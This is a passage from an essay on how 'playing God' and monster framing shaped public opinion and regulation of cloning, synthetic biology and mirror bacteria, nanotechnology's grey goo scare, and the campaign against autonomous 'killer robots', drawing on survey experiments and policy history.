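A ban on reproductive cloning was easy to pass because the forbidden act could be defined in one sentence and hardly anyone wanted to do it. The Congressional Research Service surveyed the groups and public figures in the debate and found only two supporters: an Italian fertility doctor, and a company founded by the leader of a sect that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth. No industry stood to lose money, and no patients were waiting for treatment. Monster and creation framing may have made politicians keener to be seen acting, but it did not have to overcome serious opposition. When a bill also covered research, it drew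 opponents with money, prestige and sick relatives, and comparisons to Frankenstein were not enough to defeat them. Americans who insisted on banning both reproductive cloning and research got neither ban from Congress. The lesson for campaigners is to keep a popular ban on one clearly defined act separate from a disputed ban on the work that leads up to it.

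## Synthetic biology and the charge of playing God

"Creating life" is much harder to define than cloning a baby. In May 2010, newspapers around the world reported that the American biologist Craig Venter had created life, and the official response depended partly on whether he really had.

Synthetic biology uses engineering methods to build organisms that do something new, such as making fuel or vaccines. Venter was already famous for beating a public consortium in the race to read the human genome.

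### The bacterium with a manufactured genome

On 20 May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute (2010) announced the "first self-replicating, synthetic bacterial cell". Its researchers started from the known DNA sequence of a bacterium, *Mycoplasma mycoides*. They ordered 1,078 short, overlapping pieces of DNA from a manufacturer and used yeast cells to join them into a genome of 1.08 million letters. Then they transplanted this genome into cells of a related species. Two days later they could see colonies of bacteria that contained only the synthetic DNA.

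An earlier attempt had failed because a single letter was missing from an essential gene. The team also wrote coded messages into the DNA, including a line from James Joyce, "to recreate life out of life". The line describes the experiment fairly well, since the new genome worked only inside a cell that was already alive. The Nobel laureate biologist David Baltimore said that Venter "has not created life, only mimicked it". He probably spoke for most experts, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Reactions to Venter's Latest Synthetic Biology Announcement*.

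The press was less careful. *The Economist* ran the headline "And man made life", one of several in *Creating life and the media*. Ball (2010) noted that many reports compared Venter to Frankenstein, and that *The Observer* mistakenly credited him with creating human life. The *Daily Mail* warned that one laboratory mistake could cause a plague that kills millions.

Headlines about creating life date back more than a century. Porcar and Peretó (2018) quote an 1899 report in *The Chicago Tribune* about Jacques Loeb, who had used chemicals to make unfertilised sea urchin eggs develop. The newspaper called this a long step towards creating "life in a test tube". Loeb complained in *Science* that he had not authorised any of the newspaper statements about his work.

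Venter called his bacterium the first self-replicating species "whose parent is a computer", as The Irish Times' *Scientific showman out to dazzle the world with genetics* reported. Schummer (2016), in *‘Are You Playing God?’*, criticises him for telling journalists that the cell came from "four bottles of chemicals", which left out the yeast and the living host. Some bioethicists went further than the scientists. Soft Machines' *Digital vitalism* quotes the philosopher Julian Savulescu saying that Venter was "going towards the role of God".

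Schummer also describes an analysis of online news from the following week. The accusation that Venter was playing God dominated in Catholic, Anglican and Hindu countries. Frankenstein was the most common comparison in mainly Protestant parts of Europe, and Pandora's box was popular in most Orthodox countries. The accusation of playing God did not appear in reports from Israel, the Arab countries, China and Japan, though some Arab commentators criticised him harshly.

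The Vatican's newspaper called the work interesting and rejected any comparison with divine creation, but several news organisations ran the headline "Church warns cell scientists not to play God". Schummer treats this as proof that the stereotype could not be corrected. The headline did have some basis, because Bishop Domenico Mogavero, who chaired the Italian bishops' legal affairs committee, had warned that "pretending to be God and parroting his power of creation is an enormous risk".

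### Prudent vigilance

On 20 May, the day of the announcement, President Obama asked his bioethics commission to review synthetic biology. The request came too early to be a response to days of alarming headlines, although the White House may have expected them. Obama gave the commission six months to find "appropriate ethical boundaries" and to make sure that America benefited from the field.

The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues held three public meetings and published its report, *New Directions*, in December 2010. It concluded that Venter's result "does not amount to creating life as either a scientific or a moral matter". Venter's team had copied the genome of an existing species, with some changes, and put it into a living cell. The commission saw no reason for a moratorium or new federal regulations.

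The US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues recommended "prudent vigilance" toward synthetic biology. Officials would keep assessing risks and benefits before and after projects began, and could limit a technology's use when necessary. The commission wanted the White House to coordinate these reviews, and it wanted risks assessed before any synthetic organism was released outdoors. It also called for ethics training for engineers and an independent website to check public claims about synthetic biology.

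A coalition of 58 environmental, public interest and religious groups called for strong federal oversight, according to BioEdge's *Synthetic biology report under fire*. The groups complained that the commission had ignored the precautionary principle and trusted too much in "suicide genes", which are supposed to kill organisms that escape. Even these critics argued mostly about containment, much as Jonathan King had in Cambridge when he decided not to raise sacrilege.

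Creation language led to so little law partly because the commission could refute the claim that anyone had created life. Once the members had established that the host cell was alive, they could reject the claim and move on. They could not have dismissed evidence of a dangerous organism so easily.

The commission considered the moral objection separately. Gutmann, its chair, writes in *The Ethics of Synthetic Biology* (2011) that members were not persuaded that the field violated the proper relationship between people and nature. They thought opponents had overlooked how much synthetic biology resembled earlier science and how little it could yet do. This is a reasonable answer to someone who accepts genetic engineering but objects to Venter's work, though someone who objects to both will find it irrelevant.

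Other explanations have little to do with language. Synthetic biology had not hurt anyone, and shoppers had no reason to fear finding it in their food. The commission also followed a principle of "regulatory parsimony", recommending only as much oversight as was truly necessary, so it would probably have rejected new regulations even if the coverage had been quieter. According to Schummer, American reports contained little religious language and a good deal of national pride. The charge of playing God was therefore weaker in the United States than in many countries that had no authority over Venter's laboratory.

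### What the experiments found

A small experiment suggests that the word "create" can make people view synthetic biology more negatively. In *Word selection affects perceptions of synthetic biology*, Pearson, Snell and colleagues (2011) gave 100 people one of two nearly identical descriptions of the field, one using "create" and the other "construct", and analysed 81 of the responses. Readers of the "create" version had more negative views, and chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time.

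Pearson and colleagues report an effect size of 0.30, but their test statistic implies about 0.6. With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to more than 1. An effect of 0.6 would be around fifteen times the average for metaphorical wording in the meta-analysis by Brugman and colleagues, so the finding needs to be replicated with more participants before anyone relies on it.

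Surprisingly, less religious readers seemed to react more strongly to the word, though that result could easily be due to chance. Dragojlovic and Einsiedel (2013), in *Playing God or just unnatural?*, found a different pattern in existing attitudes. In a large 2010 survey of 32 European publics, people who believed in God were more likely to disapprove of synthetic biology. Among weak believers, this seemed to be because they more readily thought of genetic manipulation as interfering with nature. Strong believers also had a theological objection, that only God should make new types of organism.

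The survey was almost certainly the Eurobarometer described in the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*. It covered 30,800 people in February 2010, so the disapproval came before the headlines about Venter. The two findings are compatible if strong believers object regardless of the wording and less religious people are easier to sway. But Dragojlovic and Einsiedel did not vary what people read, so their survey can't show whether accusing scientists of playing God changes anyone's mind.

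*Framing Synthetic Biology* tested the related charge of unnaturalness in an experiment within a national survey of Canadian adults. Calling an application unnatural made people view it more negatively only when one of its features made the charge seem relevant, such as the use of genes from very dissimilar organisms. Such a feature did not worsen people's views unless opponents drew attention to it. People who regarded nature as sacred or spiritual responded most, as Nisbet would expect. The charge apparently has to fit both the technology and the audience to be persuasive.

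In the first study in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (Waytz and Young, 2019), 82 Americans rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures involved playing God, and 82 others rated how morally acceptable the procedures were. The second group tended to rate a procedure as less acceptable the more the first group saw it as playing God (a correlation of −0.50, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

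In a second study, 365 people gave both ratings to four practices. The correlation was −0.45 for genetically modified organisms, −0.43 for childhood vaccines, −0.25 for drones that fire missiles autonomously and −0.17 for technologies that warm the climate. People who find vaccines immoral also tend to see them as playing God, which should worry anyone tempted to use the charge for a good cause.

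Waytz and Young then measured how much playing God bothers people in general, with statements such as "playing God is morally wrong". They compared the scores with three decisions:

- Among 304 people allocating money to government agencies, those with higher scores gave less to the National Science Foundation (a correlation of about −0.30) and more to defence and prisons.
- Among 275 people who could keep a 30-cent bonus or donate it, those with higher scores gave slightly less to stem cell research (−0.13).
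- Among 306 people dividing 30 cents between two charities that fight vitamin A deficiency, those with higher scores gave relatively less to the one developing golden rice (also −0.13), even though the researchers had told them it was the better solution.

A correlation of −0.13 means that the scores account for less than 2 percent of the variation in what people gave. Waytz and Young acknowledge that the causation could also run the other way, since people who dislike a technology may use "playing God" to justify their dislike.

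Waytz and Young's next two studies looked at novelty. They told 494 people about an established medical procedure with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. People still rated the new procedure higher for playing God (3.36 against 3.09 out of 7) and slightly less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26). Waytz and Young report effect sizes of 0.42 and 0.32, but they used a formula for comparing two answers by the same person. The differences are about 0.14 and 0.11 when divided by the standard deviation of the answers. In a repeat with 903 people, novelty made a scientific practice seem more like playing God but had no such effect on a way of sentencing drug offenders.

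In the last study, thinking about playing God apparently made people more accepting of science, an awkward result for campaigners. Waytz and Young asked some people to write about a time when they had played God, others about a time when someone they knew had, and a control group about cooking a meal. Everyone then rated the same 19 scientific procedures. Acceptance averaged 4.06 and 4.04 in the two "playing God" groups and 3.82 in the control group, an effect size of 0.20. Perhaps the writing task made playing God seem ordinary, since one participant wrote about giving birth and another about deciding which garden bugs to kill.

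This doesn't show that accusing a scientist of playing God would make people view the scientist more favorably, because remembering a childhood experience with bugs is very different from reading an accusation. The result is also less secure than it looks, because Waytz and Young excluded everyone who said they could not write the example, leaving 743 of 890 people. If the people most offended by the idea were the least able to recall doing it, excluding them would raise the average in the "playing God" groups. Waytz and Young checked whether the unequal group sizes explained the result and concluded that they did not.

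### Disapproval and support for rules

These studies measured approval, funding and donations, not support for licences, inspections or safety tests. They provide some evidence that creation framing can increase moral disapproval among people who already hold nature sacred, but hardly any that it increases demand for regulation. In a poll that accompanied the *Daily Mail* article, 60 percent of respondents opposed Venter's research when asked whether scientists should "be allowed to create synthetic life". But newspaper readers who choose to answer a poll are not a representative sample, and they could not choose careful oversight instead of a ban.

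Few people raise the playing-God objection themselves when they discuss a particular use of synthetic biology. *Genetically engineered heat-resistant coral* found that only about 7 percent of survey respondents made comments rejecting human interference in nature, although of all the negative themes, this one had the strongest link with low support. The UK government's *Engineering biology public trust survey findings* report that large majorities were comfortable with every application they were asked about, and that their top priority was proof of safety. Campaigners will therefore probably reach more people by talking about testing than about sacrilege.

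The charge of playing God may still be worth listening to. *Playing God and tampering with nature* (Carter, Mankad and colleagues, 2021) describes both phrases as popular labels for real concerns. According to *Public attitudes to potential synthetic cells applications*, secular critics use the "playing God" argument more than theologians do, and it often expresses a fear of human error and unintended consequences. Regulators can address those fears once people state them directly.

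### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 prominent researchers asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules could come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses mainly one. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* explains that natural DNA is built from "right-handed" parts and proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have DNA built from left-handed parts and proteins built from right-handed ones.

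Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported that the researchers feared such bacteria could infect people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked. They published a 299-page technical report and estimated that the organism was probably at least a decade away.

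The researchers' warning about mirror life was at least as frightening as anything newspapers wrote about Venter. But the researchers named the organism, explained how it could cause harm, identified the step nobody should take, and said what would change their minds. A statement from a conference in February 2025, fifty years after Asilomar, said that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Nearly 100 experts signed it, according to ECOticias.

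International bodies responded quickly to the prospect of mirror life, even though the technology does not exist. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and Britain's main public research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. Scientists and policymakers met in Paris in June 2025 and later in Manchester. In March 2026, the UN's scientific advisory board warned that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. Laboratories had already built some of the parts, including enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material.

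None of these steps legally prevents anyone from making a mirror bacterium. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. It thought regulating the key enabling technologies would need more discussion. Such regulation faces the same difficulty that stalled the cloning bills, because few people want a mirror bacterium but drug developers have uses for mirror molecules.

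The 2024 warning about mirror bacteria had more effect on policy than the 2010 talk of creating life. It led a UN committee to call for a moratorium, while the American commission had rejected one for synthetic biology. Other differences may matter more than the wording. In 2024 scientists asked for the halt, as Paul Berg's group had in 1974, whereas in 2010 the scientist in the headlines was defending his work. The hazard was also more serious, and little would be lost by stopping early. An experiment could separate the effect of the wording from these other factors by giving people the same warning about mirror bacteria, with and without the charge of playing God, and asking which rules they would support.

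## Nanotechnology and the grey goo scenario

Scientists fear that mirror bacteria could multiply unchecked. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler described a similar danger from machines, which he called grey goo. Tiny robots might keep copying themselves out of everything they touched, including living things, until only robots were left. Nobody has built such a robot. The companies selling nanotechnology in the early 2000s were putting very small particles into sunscreen, clothes and tennis rackets. Toxicologists worried that these particles might harm people's lungs, and the rules that followed dealt with the particles, although grey goo had made the headlines.

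Nanotechnology means making and using things that measure roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Substances can behave differently at this scale, which makes nanomaterials useful but also means a chemical with a good safety record may be harmful as a much finer powder.

### From Drexler's book to Prince Charles

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* proposed "assemblers", machines that would build things atom by atom. An assembler that could also build another assembler would be a replicator. In his example, a replicator copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours and 36 doublings, one machine has become more than 68 billion. In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth if they had enough raw material, though Drexler recognized that replicators in a bottle of chemicals would run out first. He feared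 replicators that could feed on almost anything, outcompete real bacteria and reduce the living world to dust within days.

The grey goo scenario most resembles the stock story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom becomes two brooms when he chops it in half. The machines have no malice, and the mistake is to build something that can copy itself in the open. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, proposed a narrow remedy in its guidelines, that no replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural environment. The NIH had followed the same logic when it required weakened bacteria for gene splicing.

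In his April 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three might copy themselves. He proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of research altogether.

Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) gave the scenario a monster framing by making the machines predators. A company's swarms of microscopic machines escape from a factory in the Nevada desert, learn quickly and begin to hunt people. Drexler's goo, by contrast, would destroy people without hunting them.

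Prince Charles, who had attacked GM food five years earlier, became part of the nanotechnology debate in April 2003. Times Higher Education's *IoP invites prince to meet 'grey-goo' experts* (2003) reported that he had asked to meet Royal Society scientists to discuss "enormous environmental and social risks". Other coverage focused on grey goo. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Why Charles fears grey goo nightmare", and Highfield's *Small cause for concern* (2003), in *The Spectator*, described the Prince's great worry as swarms of machines reducing everything in their path to goo. In *Will grey goo take over the world?*, Burall (2003) suspected that journalists had taken most of their information from Drexler's 17-year-old book.

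In July 2004, the Prince wrote in *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology* that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe that self-replicating robots would devour the planet. He asked instead who would bear the risks of the new materials, who would be liable for harm, and why only an estimated 5 percent of the EU's nanotechnology research money went to environmental, social and ethical questions.

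His denial is believable. According to ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince*, he had ordered several copies of *The Big Down*, the campaign group's study, and only four of its 80 pages dealt with the kind of manufacturing that might lead to grey goo. The rest covered subjects such as the health effects of particles, jobs and monopolies. But the campaigners also used similar imagery. In one sentence, ETC Group warned of both an "asbestos-like public health crisis" and a "Green Goo" catastrophe, its term for a disaster caused by combining nanotechnology with biology.

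### The 2004 report and Drexler's retreat

The government first tried to calm people down. BBC News' *Sainsbury cool on 'nano-nonsense'* (2003) reported that Lord Sainsbury, the science minister whose investments had been an issue in the GM dispute, dismissed the fear of grey goo on the radio on 28 April 2003. Within weeks he asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for an independent study. HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering Report* (2005) says he wanted a regulatory system that would "address public concerns" and still let the technology develop. Corporate Watch (2004), a group critical of big companies, thought he had wanted to "park" the controversy but had instead received a report that vindicated the critics.

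The two academies published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties* on 29 July 2004 and dealt with grey goo in an annex. Anthony Seaton, a medical scientist on the working group, recalled the discussions in Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009). He wrote that the physicists could answer the grey goo story "from first principles", but that the medical hazards were harder because so little was known about how small particles affect cells. The group therefore looked for similar materials that people had already breathed in. It compared carbon nanotubes, which are long, thin cylinders, to asbestos, and rounder particles to air pollution.

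Based on these comparisons, the report recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances, even if people had safely used the same chemical in larger pieces. It said manufacturers should have nanoparticle ingredients assessed for safety before selling them and should name them on labels. It also advised against releasing free nanoparticles to clean up polluted groundwater until scientists knew more about the effects. The academies did not recommend the moratorium that ETC Group wanted.

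Scientists also disagreed about whether Drexler's machines could exist. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that an assembler would need "fingers" to place each atom, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that his designs used no such fingers. In their published exchange of December 2003, Smalley also accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children".

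Drexler told *Nature* in June 2004 that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". That August, in "Safe exponential manufacturing", he and Chris Phoenix argued that nobody needed free-roaming replicators. Machines fixed inside a factory and fed with special materials would be more efficient, and they could not replicate out of control if something broke. Drexler and Phoenix no longer expected an accident, but they thought someone might one day build a runaway replicator on purpose, and they worried about the weapons the new factories could make.

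### Regulating nanomaterials as chemicals

Legislators mostly added nanomaterials to existing chemicals laws, which identify a substance by what it is made of, not by its size. European officials, companies and campaigners were still arguing in 2009 over whether carbon nanotubes were the same substance as graphite, according to David Santillo of Greenpeace. Some manufacturers said that certain nanotubes were just rolled-up graphite and needed no separate registration. European law also set a company's duties partly by how many tonnes it produced, which might mean little for a material active in tiny amounts.

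Santillo went through the 2004 recommendations one by one for the Responsible Nano Forum. He wrote "IF ONLY!" next to both safety assessment before sale and labelling. Andrew Maynard, a scientist who had led American government research on nanomaterial safety, noted that people had released nanoparticles into soil or groundwater at 45 sites worldwide, despite the academies' advice.

Since July 2013, cosmetics labels in the EU have had to show the word "nano" next to any nanoscale ingredient, and food labels have had to do the same since December 2014. Since January 2020, companies that register a chemical in the EU have had to supply separate safety information on its nanoscale forms. In 2022 the EU banned titanium dioxide, a white colouring that contains some nanoparticles, from food because its scientists could not rule out damage to DNA. The US Environmental Protection Agency reviews carbon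 nanotubes as new chemicals, and in 2017 it required makers of many nanoscale materials to report what they knew about them.

Berkeley, California, had acted sooner than either government. In December 2006 it required companies to disclose the nanoparticles they made or used and what they knew about the hazards. Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered a similar ordinance, but its health department advised against one in 2008, and the city chose to gather information instead. By then, thirty years after Vellucci's hearings, Cambridge had an experienced health department, and its mayor was not warning about monsters.

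### What the public had heard

Most people never noticed the scare. In a British survey published in January 2004, nine months after the grey goo headlines, only 29 percent of respondents recognised the word "nanotechnology". *Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg, 2005), a review of 20 studies for a network of American science museums, found that no more than a fifth of adults in the United States, Canada and Britain could give any definition of it.

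Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie ran the first representative American survey on nanotechnology in 2004, telephoning 1,536 adults. The Washington Times (2004) reported that 80 percent were not worried about it and about 70 percent were somewhat or very hopeful. Forty percent expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, and fewer expected the opposite. Few feared swarms like those in *Prey*, while far more worried about losing their privacy to tiny surveillance devices. Drexler's Foresight Institute welcomed these results in *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004).

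*Prey* apparently did little to change readers' opinions of nanotechnology. Flagg, whose review included Cobb and Macoubrie's survey, reports that research had found no influence of nanotechnology fiction on the public. This evidence is weak because people choose their own novels. Readers who choose *Prey* may already like technology, and may still think well of nanotechnology afterward even if the book makes them a little more nervous about it. A proper test would randomly assign people to read either *Prey* or another thriller.

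*Prey* had a clearer effect on scientists. Maynard recalled that it had sent the nanotechnology community "into a tizzy over a speculative public backlash". Researchers had watched the backlash against GM food and expected the same for nanotechnology. A monster story can therefore influence policy if policymakers expect it to change public opinion, even if it doesn't.

People who learned about nanotechnology often wanted regulation anyway. In 2005, Macoubrie held 12 discussion groups in three American cities, after giving participants a few pages of background to read. PRovoke Media's *Americans Ambivalent About Nanotechnology* reported that 55 percent wanted government oversight beyond voluntary standards and only 11 percent thought voluntary standards would be enough. The groups were not a representative sample. Participants distrusted companies because of products that had already hurt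 people, and they named Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, and dioxin, a toxic pollutant. They asked for safety tests before sale.

### Experiments on what people learn first

Most people knew little about nanotechnology, so researchers could test how the first things people learned about it affected their views. In *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology*, Cobb (2005) used an experiment within the survey of 1,536 Americans to present the subject to different people in different ways. The frames consistently affected emotions and opinions, but the changes were not especially large. Frames about specific risks and benefits had more influence than frames about whether science in general does good. A campaigner would therefore probably do better to name a particular hazard than to complain that science is out of control.

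NC State described a later experiment by Cobb, with 849 people, on using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. People who had already heard of nanotechnology became more supportive when they learned about the risks as well as the benefits, while those who had never heard of it became slightly less supportive. Showing people a picture had no overall effect, though it alarmed those new to the subject.

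Many scientists hoped that people would come to like nanotechnology as they learned about it, because those who already knew about it did. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested this hope with a survey of 1,862 Americans in December 2006. Among those who had heard at least "some" about nanotechnology, 81 percent thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, compared with 47 percent of those who had heard little or nothing. But the people who had heard more also worried less about guns, mad cow disease and pornography, which learning about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have caused.

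About 1,500 of the participants read only a two-sentence definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on benefits, such as stronger materials and cheaper energy, and one on risks, such as breathing in harmful particles and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more benefit. Kahan and colleagues had also measured people's cultural outlook. Individualists dislike restrictions on markets and private choices, while communitarians put more weight on the good of the group. Hierarchs are comfortable with differences in rank and authority, and egalitarians are not.

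| Outlook | Definition only | Definition plus risks and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The extra information left the overall average almost unchanged because it moved people in opposite directions. Kahan and colleagues overstate this result when they say it "strongly confirmed" that people divide along cultural lines. After reading the same two paragraphs, individualists and communitarians were only 0.19 points apart. The difference between hierarchs and egalitarians was not statistically significant by the usual standard, even on a lenient test that looked only for a difference in the expected direction. The result still matters to anyone planning a campaign, because a mild, balanced text was enough to start dividing people.

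The same team found that messages about nanotechnology's benefits can also backfire. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) summarises an experiment in which some people learned that nanotechnology could protect them from arsenic in groundwater or from biological weapons. These messages made nanotechnology seem more dangerous. Kahan and Rejeski suggest that alarm about arsenic and weapons spread to the technology meant to deal with them. If so, people may remember being frightened by a message but lose track of which danger it described.

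In the third main experiment, published in 2011, James Druckman and Toby Bolsen asked voters leaving polling stations near Chicago on election day in 2008 about carbon nanotubes. Some voters read that the most important thing about nanotubes was their promise for energy, and others read that it was their unknown effect on health. Some versions added a research finding, for example that mice injected with large quantities of nanotubes had reacted as they do to asbestos. These frames changed voters' support, but adding a finding made a frame hardly any more persuasive.

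When Druckman and Bolsen contacted some of the voters again and showed them new findings, the voters rated those that agreed with their existing opinions as stronger and tended to read neutral ones as support. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and it gives an advantage to whoever describes a technology first, whether with a monster or with a promise of cheap energy. The grey goo scenario could have shaped early opinions of nanotechnology in 2003, but it mostly didn't because so few people were paying attention.

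### Did grey goo distract attention from toxic particles?

People made the distraction claim almost as soon as the headlines appeared. In May 2003, Spiked's *Nanotechnology* (2003) complained that scientists were "distracted into researching and debating mythical risks". Spiked, an online magazine hostile to environmental campaigns, wanted less public worry about new technology, not more study of particles. The claim relevant here is instead that time and money spent on an imaginary danger would otherwise have gone to a real one.

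Newspaper coverage of grey goo probably drew attention away from more immediate concerns about nanotechnology. *The Big Down* was mostly about other things, but newspapers turned Prince Charles's interest in its subject into a story about grey goo. More than a year later, he had to begin his own article by denying that he believed in it. Someone who saw only the headlines would not have learned that nanoparticles were already on sale or that anyone thought they might be toxic.

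There is much less evidence that the grey goo scenario distracted officials. On 9 April 2003, before the Prince's concerns were in the news, a committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on nanotechnology and society. The witnesses included Christine Peterson, who ran Drexler's institute; Vicki Colvin, a chemist who called for research into the safety of nanomaterials; and Langdon Winner, the political theorist who had argued in 1977 that Victor Frankenstein's crime was neglect. That November, Congress passed a law to coordinate nanotechnology research. The law ordered a study of responsible development, including of self-replicating machines, but it also provided for research on environmental concerns.

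In Britain, the scare seems to have helped people worried about particles. Sainsbury commissioned the academies' study, which concentrated on toxicity, about six weeks after the grey goo headlines. Seaton thought the Prince's "royal seal of approval" on fears of grey goo, together with the campaigners' warnings, had threatened a fight like the one over GM food. Maynard could not imagine that as much work on safe nanotechnology would have been done without the study. Scientists who wanted to dismiss grey goo in public had to say which risks they did take seriously, and that led them to discuss nanotubes and asbestos.

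Governments might have acted on nanoparticles even without the grey goo scare. ETC Group was already campaigning about them, toxicologists had begun to publish worrying results, and European governments remembered the controversy over GM food. The EU's later rules also applied in countries where few people had heard of Prince Charles's views on nanotechnology. The scare most likely got Britain a good report a year or two sooner.

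Attention also brought little money. Seaton wrote that the British government set aside almost nothing new for the research the academies had asked for, although scientists put together a substantial programme from other sources. One team, at the University of Edinburgh, helped show that some long nanotubes do behave like asbestos in the body. Seaton called it unprecedented to look for the hazards of a new technology before it had hurt anyone, but biologists had done so at Asilomar in 1975.

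The physicist Richard Jones wrote in 2009 that toxicity had itself become a distraction. Because research on it started late, he argued, it dominated public discussion and crowded out the possible far-reaching consequences of nanotechnology in the longer term. Santillo similarly complained that governments and companies wanted only a highly technical debate. In 2004 the Prince had asked two questions that chemical regulators had no reason to answer: whether nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and whether companies should be able to patent processes found in nature.

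## The campaign against "killer robots"

Armies are already using weapons that need very little human control. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without a person intervening. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) described growing alarm over the use of such weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Opponents call them "killer robots". A political scientist tested that name against plainer wording within weeks of the launch of the campaign against them.

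### A name for the newspapers

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report called *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London the following April. It soon included more than 30 organisations and had the support of Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against landmines.

openDemocracy's *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?* lists the campaigners' main arguments. Autonomous weapons would not understand a situation well enough to obey the laws of war. They might make wars more common because they are easy to use. Nobody would be accountable for their mistakes, and a machine should not decide who dies.

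None of these arguments involves a robot that rebels. "Killer robot" is a fair if lurid description of a machine that kills without an operator, so it is not strictly a metaphor either. The monster framing comes from films, above all *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer system turns on humanity. Journalists made the connection at once. *The Economist* titled a blog post "Terminator or Robocop?" in May 2013, and a year later *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations", a reference to the title of the second Terminator film.

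The political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended their main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). In a 2013 discussion on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, she said her conversations with campaigners suggested that the name "killer robots" had always been more about engaging the media, and that it seemed to have worked. Carpenter says in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that most of the science fiction references came from journalists and independent bloggers rather than the campaign groups.

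The campaigners did sometimes refer to films. In February 2014 Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, responded to a new version of *RoboCop* with a post called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". The film suited them better than *The Terminator* because its plot involves a company trying to overturn a law against armed robots. That May, a week before the first UN meeting on autonomous weapons, Wareham published "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

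The name probably brought attention, though it is hard to say how much, because the campaign also had a Nobel laureate, a well-known human rights group and, from 2015, an open letter against the weapons signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Still, the name remains in headlines after 13 years, which is rare for a campaign slogan. News agencies now put it in quotation marks or attribute it to critics, as *The Daily Telegraph* did with "Frankenstein" foods.

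### Testing the label

Gregory McNeal, writing in *Forbes* shortly before the launch, accused Human Rights Watch of using "scare tactics" to simplify a complex issue. Carpenter realised that a survey could test this claim about public opinion. In May 2013 the polling company YouGov put her questions to 1,000 Americans.

The first question asked how people felt about leaving targeting decisions to machines. Half read a version in dry military language about "weapons", and the other half read one about "lethal robots". The second question asked whether they supported the new campaign, which was described to half of them as a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons and to the other half as the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

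In the survey, 55 percent opposed the weapons, including nearly 40 percent who were strongly opposed, while 26 percent were in favour and 18 percent were not sure. The campaign for a ban had the support of 53 percent. The wording made almost no difference to either answer, and any difference was within the survey's margin of error. Carpenter concluded that people fear the machines themselves, whatever they are called, and that campaigners were "channeling popular concern" rather than creating it.

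Her conclusion is mostly right, but the survey could only have detected a fairly large effect. With 500 people in each group, the gap would have to be about six percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The experiments on metaphor suggest that one monster word moves policy views by one or two points, which this survey would almost certainly have missed. The first comparison was also weaker than it might have been, because the plainer wording, according to openDemocracy, was "robotic weapons", which still brings robots to mind.

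The timing supports Carpenter more strongly. The campaign was only a few weeks old, so most of the people surveyed had probably never heard of it, and it could hardly have created opposition in more than half the country.

Carpenter sorted the first 500 or so respondents' written explanations and found that opponents of the weapons most often said machines cannot match human judgement in a particular situation. Many mentioned accountability, empathy or the risk of error, and a significant number called the idea terrifying or repulsive. One person who was unsure about the weapons mentioned "the terminator in real life", but first raised a more ordinary worry about room for error.

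In Kathy Hudson's poll on cloning, by contrast, the wording had a large effect, probably because people couldn't tell from the technical term what the procedure was. "Fully autonomous weapons" already names the feature that bothers people, so a more frightening name adds little.

### Science fiction fans

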